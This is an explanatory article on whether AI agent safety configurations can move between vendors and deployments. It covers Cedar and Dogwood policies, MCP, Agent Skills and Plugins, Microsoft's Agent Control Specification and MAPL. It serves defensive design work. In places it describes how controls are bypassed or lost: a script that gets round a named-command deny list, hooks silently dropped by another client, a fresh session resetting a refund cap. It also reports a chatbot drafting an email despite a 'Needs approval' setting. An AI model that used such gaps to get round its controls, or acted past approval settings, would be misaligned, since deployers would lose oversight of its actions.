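# Should safety configurations for AI agents be portable across vendors and deployments?

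## What is a safety configuration, and what would it mean to move one?

A safety configuration is everything an organisation (the deployer) sets to limit and supervise an AI agent: rules about what the agent may do, points at which a person must approve an action, limits on file and network access, separate models that screen text, and logs. The vendor is the company that supplies the agent product, whether or not it also trains the model inside. Most deployers write their settings in the format that one vendor's product accepts, so they have to rewrite much of the configuration if they change vendors. A configuration is portable if it can be moved to another product or installation and still work as intended. People disagree about whether safety configurations should be portable, partly because they mean different things by "move".

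### The agent loop

An agent can return text like an ordinary chatbot, but it can also pay out money, edit files or write to a database. Marc Brooker, in *Agent Safety is a Box* (January 2026), defines an agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is any function the model can request by name.

The agent client is the program that runs the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The client assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it returns a request, the client runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls before the model returns a final answer.

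In this loop the model produces only text, and the client, or a tool behind it, carries out any action. Ordinary software can therefore refuse a request before it is carried out, and the place in the loop where it does so is called an enforcement point. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company where Brooker works, bases its case for outside controls on this chance to refuse. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that models do not reliably tell commands from data, so a deployer should treat the model as an untrusted actor. A refund limit at the enforcement point holds whatever the model writes, while a limit in the prompt works only if the model complies, and text in a customer's message can lead it not to (security engineers call this prompt injection).

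It holds only for calls that pass through the enforcement point. In Brooker's design, the environment that hosts the agent blocks all network traffic except to one gateway, which checks every tool call. Codex's sandbox is narrower, restricting file and network access only for the client's own tool for running shell commands. Bolin notes that tools a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching tools to agents, are outside the sandbox and need their own protections.

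### A refund rule in Cedar

An online retailer might let its customer-service agent issue refunds below 500 dollars. Brooker's post contains such a rule, written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for writing rules about who may do what. The rule permits the user named "refund-agent" to call the refund tool through one gateway when the amount is less than 500.

A policy engine is software that takes a policy and a description of a proposed action and returns a verdict. Cedar denies a request if any "forbid" rule matches it. Otherwise, Cedar allows the request if at least one "permit" rule matches and denies it if none does. The order of the rules does not matter. A refund of 450 dollars is therefore allowed, and a refund of 500 dollars is denied.

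AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a business requirement of 500 dollars or less, but implements it with a rule that permits only amounts below 500. The error makes the rule stricter, and it arose in turning one English sentence into one line of code within a single company's documentation. A translation loss occurs when someone rewrites a policy for another system and a restriction changes or disappears, which may make the policy more permissive instead of stricter.

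Cedar leaves out loops and stored state, so other software can analyse a policy mathematically and prove that a rule never matches anything, or that a revised version permits more than the old one. But Cedar treats each request in isolation, so it cannot express rules such as "only after a supervisor has approved" or "no more than three refunds an hour". In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose conditions can refer to earlier events. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that policies with such conditions lose the formal analysis. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. In late 2025 AWS contributed Cedar to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body that hosts open-source projects, so AWS no longer runs Cedar alone.

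### The rest of the configuration

The refund rule is a small part of what constrains this agent. The table lists what the retailer's whole configuration might include. The last column gives plausible claims, though a contract may settle them differently.

| Part | In the refund agent | Who writes it | Where it sits | Who could claim it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | Refunds below 500 dollars | Retailer's security or compliance team | A policy file, loaded into the vendor's policy engine | Retailer |
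| Approval thresholds | A supervisor approves larger refunds | Retailer picks the number, vendor builds the approval step | Policy engine or client settings | Retailer for the number, vendor for the mechanism |
| Identity and credentials | The "refund-agent" account and its access token | Retailer's identity administrators | Identity provider | Retailer for the account, provider for its software |
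| Network and file limits | No traffic except through the gateway | Retailer's operations staff, on top of vendor defaults | Settings of the hosting environment | Retailer for its settings, vendor for the defaults |
| Written instructions | Tone, and when to offer a refund | Vendor and retailer, each a part | Vendor's client or server, retailer's own files | Each for its own text |
| Guardrail models and thresholds | Reject text that contains a Social Security number | Vendor supplies the model, retailer picks the check | Vendor's service, with the threshold in the policy | Vendor for the model, retailer for the threshold |
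| Logs | Each refund call and its verdict | Software, automatically | Vendor's monitoring service | Retailer, subject to its customers' privacy rights |
| Tests | Simultaneous refunds must not beat a cap | Engineers on either side, after a mistake | Code repository or vendor's test tools | Whoever wrote them, often both |

The approval rule depends on the other rules in its set. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a retail bank that requires a supervisor's approval, no more than 30 minutes old and for the same charge, before any refund above 500 dollars. Dogwood expresses this as a prohibition with an exception. Suppose the retailer copies that rule and sets it beside Brooker's. If a supervisor approves a refund of 600 dollars, the engine still denies it, because the exception only lifts the prohibition, and the only permit in the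 set covers refunds below 500 dollars. The bank's version works because another of its rules permits refunds up to 2,500 dollars.

Customers choose approval settings, but the effect of those settings also depends on how the vendor's client implements them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking anyone, apparently because a model had reviewed the action in the user's place.

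The refund rule has no effect without a way to identify the agent. The agent's username comes from a signed token that the model cannot alter, whereas the refund amount comes from the model's own tool call. Such a credential establishes who the agent is but not what it may do, a distinction that *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) emphasizes. The distinction is sound, though Uchibeke has an interest in it as the founder of the company behind one of the proposed permission formats. The paper also distinguishes permission rules from sandboxes. In its example, an agent with a limit of 100 dollars per transaction charges 500 through a payment service that the sandbox allows it to reach. The sandbox lets the charge pass because the address is permitted and the sandbox has no rule about amounts.

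Written instructions come from several sources. In Codex, some come with the client and vary by model, others come from the user's configuration files, and OpenAI's server controls the system message, which has the highest priority. Some requirements can't be enforced by a policy engine. AWS gives the example of telling an agent to act in the customer's best financial interest. This names no action or field that the engine could check, so it belongs in instructions, training and evaluation.

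A guardrail model is a second AI model that judges whether an input, action or output breaks a policy. It typically returns a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the system refuses. If the deployer's policy document doesn't specify a threshold, AWS's authoring tool inserts a default. In the bank example, the default for the Social Security number check is 0.2, so the bank's policy includes a number that nobody at the bank chose.

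Dogwood's caps and approval rules depend on the current session's history, so the event log is an input to their decisions as well as a record. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the caller supplies the session's identifier and that a new session starts a new count. A limit of three refunds an hour is therefore weak against anyone who can open a new session.

Tests record what has gone wrong before. InfoQ describes a trace that would make a good test. Three transfers of 2,000 dollars arrive at the same moment under a cap of 5,000. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a policy that adds up requested transfers denies the third. The two policies differ by one word. A retailer that had lost money this way would want to run that test on every later version of its rules, including a version for a different vendor. AWS also lets customers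 run a policy in a mode that only logs its decisions, which helps them validate the policy before enforcement, according to the launch post.

### Who owns it

Standard contracts divide property into broad classes that do not exactly match those in the table. Under Sierra's *Platform Services Agreement*, which covers customer-service agents, the vendor solely owns "Sierra IP" and the customer owns "Customer Materials". A refund rule that a retailer's employee typed into Sierra's product could plausibly be either, depending on how the contract defines the two terms. Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* gives the vendor ownership of the workflows, processes and know-how it provides, and of all improvements to them, but not of customer data. If the vendor's engineers wrote the approval workflow during installation, the vendor has the better claim to it.

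Customers have a stronger claim to their written instructions. Anthropic's terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* leave the customer all rights to its inputs, as does a 2025 services agreement from OpenAI. An instruction that a customer sends to a model is an input on any natural reading. Kustomer (2026), which makes customer-service software, goes further and refers to "Client-owned configurations".

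A customer can be responsible for a configuration even when it is unclear who owns it. Sierra's *Horizons Service Specific Terms*, which govern agents that act without human review of each step, treat whatever an agent does in line with the customer's configuration as authorised by the customer. They also require the customer to judge whether the agent is fit for its purpose. A customer with that responsibility has a fair argument for being able to read the configuration and keep a copy, though the copy might not run anywhere else.

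### Three kinds of move

**Changing vendor.** The retailer replaces the agent product but keeps its refund desk, customers and 500-dollar limit. The rule's purpose stays the same, so the new product needs to find the same facts (who is calling, which tool, what amount) and return the same verdicts. Brooker's rule would need editing, even though Cedar is open, because it contains the identifier of one AWS gateway.

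**Reuse in another deployment.** A deployment is one agent that an organisation has installed for one purpose, with its own tools, data and users. The retailer might stay with AWS and copy the refund policy to an agent that serves business accounts. The policy engine would be the same, but the deployment around it would differ. AWS points out that the engine compares amounts in whatever units the tool declares. If the first refund tool counts in cents, a $500 limit is correctly written as 50,000. Copied unchanged to a tool that counts in dollars, the policy would still pass every syntax check but would permit refunds of up to almost $50,000.

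**Sharing with other organisations.** The retailer might also give its policy to a competitor or publish it. Uchibeke's proposed format includes ready-made policy packs for this purpose, including one for refunds. The refund pack denies any amount above a maximum stored in each agent's own credential, so organisations can share the rule without revealing their limits. They have reason to keep the limits private, since a fraudster who knew the limit was 500 dollars could ask for 499.

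An argument for one of these moves often fails for the others. One argument is that customers should be able to take their rules with them because they wrote them and answer for the results. That is a good reason to let the retailer take its rules to a new vendor, but it doesn't show that the rules suit the business-accounts agent. It also counts somewhat against sharing the rules, because an owner may keep its property secret. The case for sharing is that it helps others who face the same hazards, though a plain description of the three simultaneous transfers might provide most of that benefit without any code. Evidence that permissions depend on context, which Michael and Roesner stress, weighs heavily against copying a policy to new users and new tools. It weighs less against a change of vendor, where the users and tools stay the same, though the old agent client was also part of the context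 in which the rules worked.

There are three main positions in the debate. The first is that customers should own their safety rules and be free to take them when they leave a vendor. The second is that safety controls belong to the product and setting in which they were tested, and that moving a copy elsewhere encourages unwarranted confidence in it. The third is that organisations should share the lessons behind their configurations, such as incidents, failed rules and tests, but not move the configurations themselves.

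## What can already be moved between AI agents, and what stays behind?

A retailer that changed agent vendors at the end of 2026 could take much of its agent with it. Open formats exist for tool connections, written instructions, reusable procedures, and packages that combine several of these. Apart from one experimental field, these formats don't cover permissions, approvals or sandbox limits, so the retailer would have to set those again in the new product. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, where the shared formats are most widely used.

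### Tools, instructions and skills

A company can write one Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers tools such as "issue refund", and any agent client that supports the protocol can call those tools. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. About a year later, developers had published more than 10,000 servers, and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the protocol (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The Agentic AI Foundation now governs MCP. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up the foundation in December 2025 within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. By February 2026 it had 146 members, including large customers such as JPMorgan Chase and American Express as well as vendors (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

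For the retailer, MCP makes the refund tool portable but not the refund limit. The new agent can call "issue refund" as soon as someone connects the server, but the rule against refunds of 500 dollars or more stays in the old vendor's gateway. The retailer could build the limit into the server, which would then refuse large refunds whichever agent made the call. That works for a fixed limit, but less well for a rule that depends on a supervisor's approval or on earlier steps in the session, because the server may have no record of either.

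Written instructions move even more easily. AGENTS.md is a text file in a code repository where developers write guidance for coding agents, such as how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. OpenAI released the format in August 2025, and by December more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted it. OpenAI then gave it to the same foundation, partly so that no single company would control the format's direction. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an equivalent, CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of both kinds of file, cites a Claude Code release note that reads "Added AGENTS.md support".

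Developers also put safety rules in files like these. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) collects 18,167 configuration files from code repositories, which specify, among other things, which files an agent may modify and which actions require human approval. An earlier study by the same researchers found that most repositories contain only instruction files of the AGENTS.md kind. In those repositories, any approval rule is a sentence in a prompt. A developer can copy "Ask before you push to the main branch" to a new agent in seconds, but with either agent the rule works only if the model complies. The developers may well keep stricter settings on their own machines, which a survey of repositories doesn't cover.

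A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which explains how to carry out a task, and any scripts the task needs. Anthropic developed the format, called Agent Skills, and published it as an open specification. In December 2025, the Agentic AI Foundation did not govern the format, but the software developer Willison (2025) expected that it eventually would.

The only permission setting in any of these shared formats is the specification's optional `allowed-tools` field, which lists tools that the client may run without asking. The specification's example, `Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read`, pre-approves reading files and running any command of the version-control program git or the data tool jq. The specification marks the field as experimental and warns that support may vary between agents. Willison quoted that wording when he called the whole specification "heavily under-specified".

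A skill's author can use the field to grant permissions but not to prohibit anything or require approval. If a client ignores the field, the user probably gets some extra prompts, which is a safe way to fail. The fields that individual platforms add are a bigger concern. *Frontmatter Compatibility*, a developer's guide to the header of SKILL.md files, notes that other platforms ignore them without warning. If one of those fields restricts what the skill may do, the restriction stops applying when the skill moves to another platform.

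### Packages without permissions

Agent Plugins 1.0, published in August 2026, is a single format for packaging skills and MCP servers that belong together. Teams previously needed a separate package for each agent client. Vercel, a web-hosting company, first proposed the format, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and four rivals just agreed on one standard for AI agents*. A steering committee from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel governs it, and Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) announced in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* that Google was joining them. The project is independent of the Agentic AI Foundation and had not applied to join it, according to Kirschner (2026), writing for the committee in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*. At launch, the compatible clients were VS Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex and Kiro.

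A plugin is a folder that contains a short file named `plugin.json`, a subfolder for skills, and a file that lists MCP servers. It may also contain subfolders reserved for particular clients. The Agent Plugins specification permits ten top-level fields in `plugin.json`, such as name, version and licence, and none of them concerns permissions. If a plugin includes a "permissions" field, a conforming client must report it and ignore it. The specification also bars package files from pointing outside the plugin's folder, but notes that this does not sandbox the programs a plugin starts. It leaves sign-in and credential storage to the client, so a user who opens the plugin in a new product has to authorise its connections again.

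Kirschner's example shows how a safeguard can get lost. A company packages a deployment assistant with a skill that explains how to release software and roll it back, an MCP server that connects the agent to the live deployment platform, and a folder of hooks for one particular client. Hooks are scripts that a client runs automatically at set points, such as just before a tool call. Suppose one hook blocks any release that has not passed a health check. A colleague then opens the package in a different client, which loads the skill and the server but ignores the hooks folder. The colleague's agent can now deploy software without the automatic check. Under the specification, this is not an error, and the client does not have to report the missing part.

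The maintainers deliberately left these controls out of version 1.0. Hou and colleagues list the omissions, including a permission model, sandboxing requirements and any verification of who published a plugin. They call this "the right call" because a code editor, a command-line tool and a managed enterprise platform handle policy and approvals differently and have different obligations to their users. According to the specification's design notes, hooks and rules are still too specific to each client for a stable shared format. Kirschner adds that these features lack consistent semantics and security models across clients. The project will add a feature only when there is a concrete need and several implementers are ready to support it in the same way.

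This is a reasonable approach for a first version. A standard "ask first" setting would mislead people if one client asked a person and another asked a model. But the rule for new features has the drawback that it requires waiting for vendors to converge, when a shared format could help them do so. Vendors who benefit from keeping their controls distinct have little reason to converge quickly.

Perhaps a stronger reason for leaving permissions out is that a plugin's author is often a stranger to the organisation that installs it, and a deployer would not want a stranger's package to set its own permissions. That is a good argument against putting permissions inside plugins, but it doesn't apply to the deployer's own rules, which could move in a separate file.

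Dax Raad, who builds a framework for software developers, said he was "very much against" Agent Plugins. According to The Next Web, he objects that it is "a thin standard" whose useful parts will end up in client-specific extensions anyway. He already has a point about safety controls, since both launch posts use hooks as their example of what goes in a client's private folder. Angie Jones, a developer advocate, welcomed the standard as a single way to carry her skills between tools, and a thin standard is enough for that. Its thinness matters more to a company that has to decide whether a plugin is safe to run. Fake skills got past security scanners earlier in the year, and each client still has to deal with that problem by itself.

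### The Interoperable Context letter

In Interoperable Context (2026), an open letter dated 7 December, Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft and the workplace-software company Notion committed to making "context" more portable. The term covers a person's or company's preferences, trusted sources and ways of working. The companies want customers to share a knowledge base among many agents, reuse plugins, skills and instructions from a single source, and open documents produced by one agent in another. They name MCP, AGENTS.md, Agent Skills and Agent Plugins as the foundations, and promise to support these and develop new standards where none exist. Anthropic, Google and Amazon are not among the companies listed.

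The letter also describes what need not move. Users and platforms may expect conversation histories, memories, personalisation and "other internal states" to stay private within a product, and vendors may need to protect proprietary information about their models and systems. That exception might well cover the agent's stored approvals, such as a record that an employee once clicked "always allow" for a tool, since these could count as part of the product's internal state.

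The letter does not mention permissions, approvals, sandboxing or logs. A refund limit could arguably fall under "how we work", and the promised new standards could cover one, but the four companies have not committed to that. One of their examples is an engineering team that adopts a new coding agent already equipped to work with its code. Under the standards they name, the team would bring its instructions to the new agent but set the agent's limits from scratch.

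### What users can set in five commercial agents

How much work that involves depends on what the products let a customer set and see. Michael and Roesner tested this from the user's side in the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. For each product, they created a new account in a clean environment and looked through the menus for permission settings. Where they could, they granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a local folder. They then gave the agent tasks that needed those permissions, repeated the tasks under every available setting, revoked access, and checked whether the agent had lost it.

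Four of the five products let users choose permission settings from a fixed menu. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, had no such settings and opened Gmail freely, although the ordinary chatbot needed permission. None of the five interfaces let users write a rule with conditions, such as a limit on an amount. Three of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner also reviewed offered structured rules or user-written code.

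Agents differ in the permission settings they offer, even for simple choices. A Claude user can set a tool to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". The ChatGPT chatbot required approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to grant it in advance, so "Always allow" has no counterpart there. In Codex, a user can have a model review actions in place of a person, but this setting applies to every tool in the session, so the user cannot have a model review file edits and a person review emails.

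All five products are closed-source, so Michael and Roesner could not inspect how they represented these choices internally. They inferred the rules from what the agents did and, in Claude's case, from tool calls in the browser's log. Some of the protection came from checks that no user had chosen. When Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email worded like a typical prompt injection, it refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks. A customer who copied every visible setting to another vendor would lose that check, perhaps without knowing it existed.

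Permissions granted to the old agent can also remain after a move. In Claude Cowork, the researchers found no way to revoke folder access inside the app. A new session started without the permission, but an older session kept it and could use it again when reopened. To remove it permanently, a user had to use the operating system's controls or uninstall the app. A company that replaces such an agent therefore needs to shut down the old one as well as configure the new one.

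Two companies made all five products. The tests date from early summer, so some of these details may have changed. The study looked at menus, but many organisations configure agents through developer platforms and settings files.

### The same controls in different forms

Developer platforms let customers set more, but the same mismatch appears there. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the controls that large vendors offer while a model is in use, to find out what a regulator could require today. He concluded that 15 of 20 kinds of control already rely on technology in commercial use. He worked from vendors' documentation as of 22 May 2026 and studied AWS in less depth than the other three vendors. The table shows his findings for three controls that belong in a safety configuration.

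| Control | AWS | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening text | Paid layer with harm categories and adjustable thresholds | Anthropic's servers apply its usage policy and notify the customer of a refusal | Free classifier that the customer's software calls before or after the model | Four harm categories with five threshold values, plus some fixed filters |
| Limiting actions | Defined groups of tools for each agent | Schemas for tool inputs, and confirmation steps when the agent operates a computer | Schemas for tool inputs, plus guardrails and human approvals in its toolkit for building agents | Schemas for tool inputs, with a signature required on some tool calls |
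| Isolating tools | Account permissions, with a sandbox that the customer builds | A sandbox that the customer builds, with an example to start from | Ready-made sandbox with files, a shell and snapshots | Network perimeters, and a code-execution sandbox with usage quotas |

All four vendors offer some form of output filtering, but a customer who moves from Google to Anthropic has nowhere to enter the old thresholds, because Anthropic's screening runs on its own servers under its own policy. A customer moving the other way has to choose a threshold for each of Google's four categories with no earlier values to start from. With OpenAI's classifier, the customer's own engineers have to write the code that calls it and decide what to do with the result, so part of the control is in the customer's code.

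Tool-input schemas come closest to being portable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accept them in JSON Schema, an open format for describing data. A schema can set a maximum value for a number, so a retailer could include its refund limit and take the schema to another vendor. It would still need to test whether the new vendor enforces the limit or only shows it to the model.

Sandboxes differ mainly in who builds them. A customer who has relied on OpenAI's ready-made sandbox would have to build a replacement when moving to Anthropic or AWS, while one who built its own can probably keep much of it.

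### One source for several coding agents

Coding agents are the easiest place to compare permission settings directly, because their users can write them as text files. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a social-science study that had agents analyse data, includes the settings it used for Claude Code. The researchers wanted the agent to edit files and run scripts without asking, but to have no access to the web. Their file has four parts:

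- a default mode that accepts file edits without a prompt;
- an "allow" list that covers every shell command and all reading and writing of files;
- a "deny" list that names the built-in web tools, the download commands `curl`, `wget` and `fetch`, and private files such as stored passwords and keys;
- a switch that turns the sandbox on, and another that approves shell commands automatically while it is on.

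These parts depend on each other. The "deny" list blocks three download commands by name, but the "allow" list permits every other command, including a Python script that downloads a page without using them. The researchers would have to rely on the sandbox to stop such a script. Someone who copied only the two lists to another product would have a file that looked like a ban on web access but left an obvious way around it.

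Codex and Claude Code use different notations for permissions. The rule that allows the harmless command `git status` is `Bash(git status:*)` in Claude Code and `prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "status"], decision = "allow")` in Codex. Codex also uses different words for its verdicts, marking a command "forbidden" to deny it and "prompt" to require confirmation.

nlsmdn, a developer who switches between Claude, Codex, Gemini and opencode, got tired of keeping four configuration files in step. Permissions in particular "drift quickly", nlsmdn explains in *quickie*. The developer now keeps three lists of shell commands in a single file. The "allow" list includes commands that only read, such as `git status` and `git log`. The "deny" list includes `git push` and `git reset --hard`, which can publish or destroy work. The "ask" list contains `heroku`, a command that manages live applications. A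 short Python script converts the lists into each agent's notation. Whenever the developer tries to save a change to the repository, a second step generates all the files again and blocks the change if any existing file is out of date.

This solution takes little effort, and it prevents someone from tightening a rule for one agent and forgetting the other three. But the check compares files without running the agents. According to a note beside the "ask" list, actions on it trigger a prompt "even in auto modes", and only the client can ensure that this happens. The three lists also don't cover settings such as Claude Code's default mode or its sandbox switch, so the developer has to manage those separately for each product.

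Other portable parts can also conflict with the lists. If this developer installed a skill with the `allowed-tools` line from the Agent Skills specification, the skill would pre-approve every git command, including `git push` and the others on the "deny" list. Each client's order of precedence would determine whether those commands were blocked or approved.

The lists are in effect one developer's private standard, with a translator for each product. The developer has to repair a translator whenever a vendor changes its format, and any organisation that wants the same arrangement has to build its own. With a published format for permissions, such as the proposed Agent Control Specification, each vendor could do that work once for all its customers.

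## What standard formats have been proposed for agent permission policies?

Companies, researchers and individual developers proposed at least six formats for agent permissions in 2025 and 2026. The formats cover different things, so they compete less than their names suggest. Microsoft's format specifies when an agent client should check a policy and how it should act on the result. Others define a language for writing the rules, a credential that carries an agent's limits, a description of a whole agent, or a file of rules that a website publishes for visiting agents. None was an established standard by December 2026.

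The retailer's refund policy is a useful test for each format. Suppose the agent may refund less than 500 dollars by itself, a supervisor must approve anything larger, and the agent may issue no more than three refunds an hour. To express this policy, a format must be able to limit amounts, require a person's approval, and take earlier actions into account.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

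Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS) on 2 June as a portable standard for controlling agents while they run. It is part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, Microsoft's open-source software for policy enforcement, identity, sandboxing and audit.

In the launch post, Microsoft describes customers who had patched together classifiers, validations and custom checks, with every team building its own version. Policy engines already existed, including Cedar's and Open Policy Agent (OPA), which uses a rule language called Rego. These engines can decide whether to permit a request, but a developer still has to write code that gathers the facts, calls the engine at the right moment and applies its decision. Agent frameworks such as LangChain have slots for this code, but the slots differ, so a company that uses three frameworks has to write the same policy three times. ACS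 standardises the connecting code and leaves the rules to the engines.

The central file is a manifest, which lists the policies, the points in the agent loop where each one applies, and the agent's tools. The rules are in separate files, and the manifest gives their location. A manifest can also build on a parent manifest, so a security team could write one general manifest that every project extends.

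A client can request a verdict from ACS at eight interception points: when the agent starts, when user input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, before the final output, and when the agent shuts down. A check before a tool call can block an action such as a refund, while a check afterward can catch a prompt injection in text the tool has fetched before the model reads it.

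At each point, the client sends a snapshot, which is a record of whatever the policy might need, such as the user's role, the tools the agent has already called and any approvals. ACS turns the snapshot into a standard policy input with five parts:

- the name of the interception point;
- the item under judgement, such as the arguments of a tool call;
- the full snapshot;
- "annotations", which are the results of classifiers and other checks;
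- facts about the tool, such as its name and clearance level.

The annotations let a fixed rule use evidence from a model. For example, a classifier might score an incoming email for signs of prompt injection, and a Rego rule could deny any tool call when the score is above 0.8. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, a guide to the core software, the evidence can come from a classifier, a language model or an outside service. The manifest only declares these sources, and the client has to supply working versions. Microsoft calls ACS deterministic, but this holds only when the evidence is the same. If a retailer's new vendor uses a different classifier, the same manifest could give a different verdict on the same email.

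The launch version has four verdicts. "Allow" lets the action proceed, "warn" lets it proceed with a recorded warning, "deny" blocks it, and "escalate" sends it for approval. The version inside the toolkit, documented in Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, adds a fifth verdict, "transform", which replaces the item with an altered copy, such as a message without its account numbers. The launch version could also redact text, but through an effect attached to another verdict. Microsoft gives both versions the same number, 0.3.1-beta, so the number doesn't show which kind of redaction a manifest uses.

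ACS is fail-closed, meaning that an error leads to a refusal. If a policy doesn't load or a classifier crashes, the verdict is "deny", with a reason code that distinguishes the failure from a real policy decision. If a policy escalates an action and the client has no approval system, the client must block the action. So if a retailer moved its manifest but forgot to connect the supervisors' approval queue, large refunds would be blocked, which is inconvenient but much better than letting them through without approval.

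ACS does not store history, so the client has to include any relevant history in every snapshot. The retailer could write "no more than three refunds an hour" in Rego, but its client would have to count the refunds. The client also has to track whether the agent has read sensitive data. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to the messaging service Slack. Posting a meeting summary is fine, but the same access becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. The client labels the data that the agent has read, the manifest states what the Slack tool is cleared for, and a rule compares the two. The rule can't make that comparison if the client fails to attach the label.

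### From a proposed email to a denial

Microsoft illustrates ACS with an agent that must not send email outside the company. The check works as follows:

1. The model requests the tool `send_email`, with an outside address in the `to` field.
2. Before running the tool, the client puts the request into a snapshot and calls ACS at the `pre_tool_call` point.
3. ACS finds the manifest's entry for that point, which gives the location of the tool's name and arguments within the snapshot and names the policy to apply.
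4. ACS looks up `send_email` in the manifest's list of tools and adds its clearance level, "internal", to the policy input. This manifest declares no classifiers, so there is no other evidence to collect.
5. The policy engine runs the Rego rule on the input. The rule denies external recipients, so the result is "deny".
6. ACS puts the result into its standard form and returns it to the client, which must not run the tool.

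Only the client can carry out the verdict, because in the usual security terms ACS is the decision point and the client is the enforcement point. Microsoft's sample code checks only that the verdict equals "deny", so a client that received this verdict and sent the email anyway would still pass.

The rule also needs a definition of "external", such as a list of the company's own domains, which the deployer has to maintain. It covers only requests that look like emails, so an agent that can also run shell commands might send a message from a script.

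### What the cross-language tests establish

Microsoft shows the email example in Python and Node. Both programs load the same manifest, submit the same snapshot and receive the same denial. The project also has automated tests that check that its .NET and Rust libraries return identical verdicts for identical snapshots. Microsoft concludes that the controls "follow the agent" when it moves, for example, from a Python service to a Node one.

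The tests are useful evidence that the libraries pass data to the engine and back without changing it. But all the libraries use the same core program, written in Rust, so we would expect them to agree. It would be more informative if another company wrote its own version from the specification and got the same verdicts.

The tests also begin with a finished snapshot. When a retailer changes vendor, the new client has to build the snapshot, and it may use another name for the email tool, put the recipient in a different field or leave out earlier tool calls. The tests don't cover these differences or check whether a client follows the verdict. They support a claim about moving an agent between programming languages, which is a smaller change than moving it between vendors.

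### Who uses ACS

Microsoft's documentation includes endorsements from eleven partners, among them IBM, KPMG and the agent framework CrewAI, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Amazon. IBM and KPMG refer to their experience with the specification, in KPMG's case during a private preview. The endorsement from Zscaler, a security company, is about agent security in general and doesn't mention ACS.

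Geordie, a partner that sells software for governing agents, provides firmer evidence. Its product, Beam, lets customers import and export policies in ACS formats, so at least one other company has built on the specification. Geordie still presents Beam as the main place to write and apply controls, and ACS as an additional way to reach other environments.

Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* documents an integration between the toolkit and the Strands agent framework that uses its own policy format instead of ACS. The format's effects are "allow", "deny" and "steer". "Steer" gives the model feedback, and ACS has no verdict by that name. The integration also has an error setting called "proceed", whereas an error in ACS always produces a denial.

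The consultancy Rubinlake placed the wider toolkit in its "assess" category, which recommends trying it on a small scale. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit* explains that the project was only months old and that the firm had "no cited production deployments to reason from". In August, Microsoft (2026) was still promoting ACS with a tutorial on building a safe agent. ACS is open source but remains one vendor's project. Its documentation describes it as a public preview and warns that details of the manifest may change.

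### Languages for the rules

ACS needs rules to run, and two research projects have designed languages for writing them. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, propose MAPL, which makes it impossible for a lower-level policy to loosen a higher-level one. A MAPL policy has three parts: *R*, the operations it allows; *D*, the operations it denies; and *C*, further constraints such as a maximum amount. When two policies apply, MAPL combines them as follows:

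- R = R₁ ∩ R₂, so both policies must allow an operation;
- D = D₁ ∪ D₂, so either policy can deny it;
- C = the stricter of C₁ and C₂ for each constraint.

Suppose the retailer's company-wide policy allows all payment tools and caps refunds at 500 dollars, while the support team's policy allows only the refund tool and caps refunds at 2,000 dollars. Together they allow only the refund tool, with a cap of 500 dollars. The team can narrow its permissions but can't raise the cap. In Cedar, by contrast, adding a "permit" rule for refunds up to 2,000 dollars would raise the cap, unless a "forbid" rule blocked them.

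Rajagopalan and Rao prove that adding a policy can never expand what an agent may do, so a company could adopt a stranger's MAPL policy as an extra layer without granting any new permission. But the proof doesn't cover removing a layer, and under MAPL's rules an absent policy contributes no constraints. If the retailer moved the support team's policy to a new system and forgot the company-wide one, the refund cap would rise from 500 dollars to 2,000.

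MAPL's strictness also makes exceptions awkward. It has no overrides, because an override would invalidate the proofs. Administrators instead create temporary groups that expire after a set time. An emergency team, for example, would get its own policy for the day.

Rajagopalan and Rao also argue that MAPL needs far fewer policies than older systems, with about log *M* + *N* policies for *M* users and *N* resources instead of *M* × *N* separate rules. For a company with 100 tools and 4,096 employees in groups of eight, that would be 104 policies instead of 409,600 rules. But the logarithm counts the levels of the hierarchy, so it gives the number of group policies that apply to one employee. A company of this shape has 585 groups. If every group had its own policy, the company would need 685 policies, and the number would grow in proportion to its workforce. The saving is still large, but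 smaller than the formula suggests.

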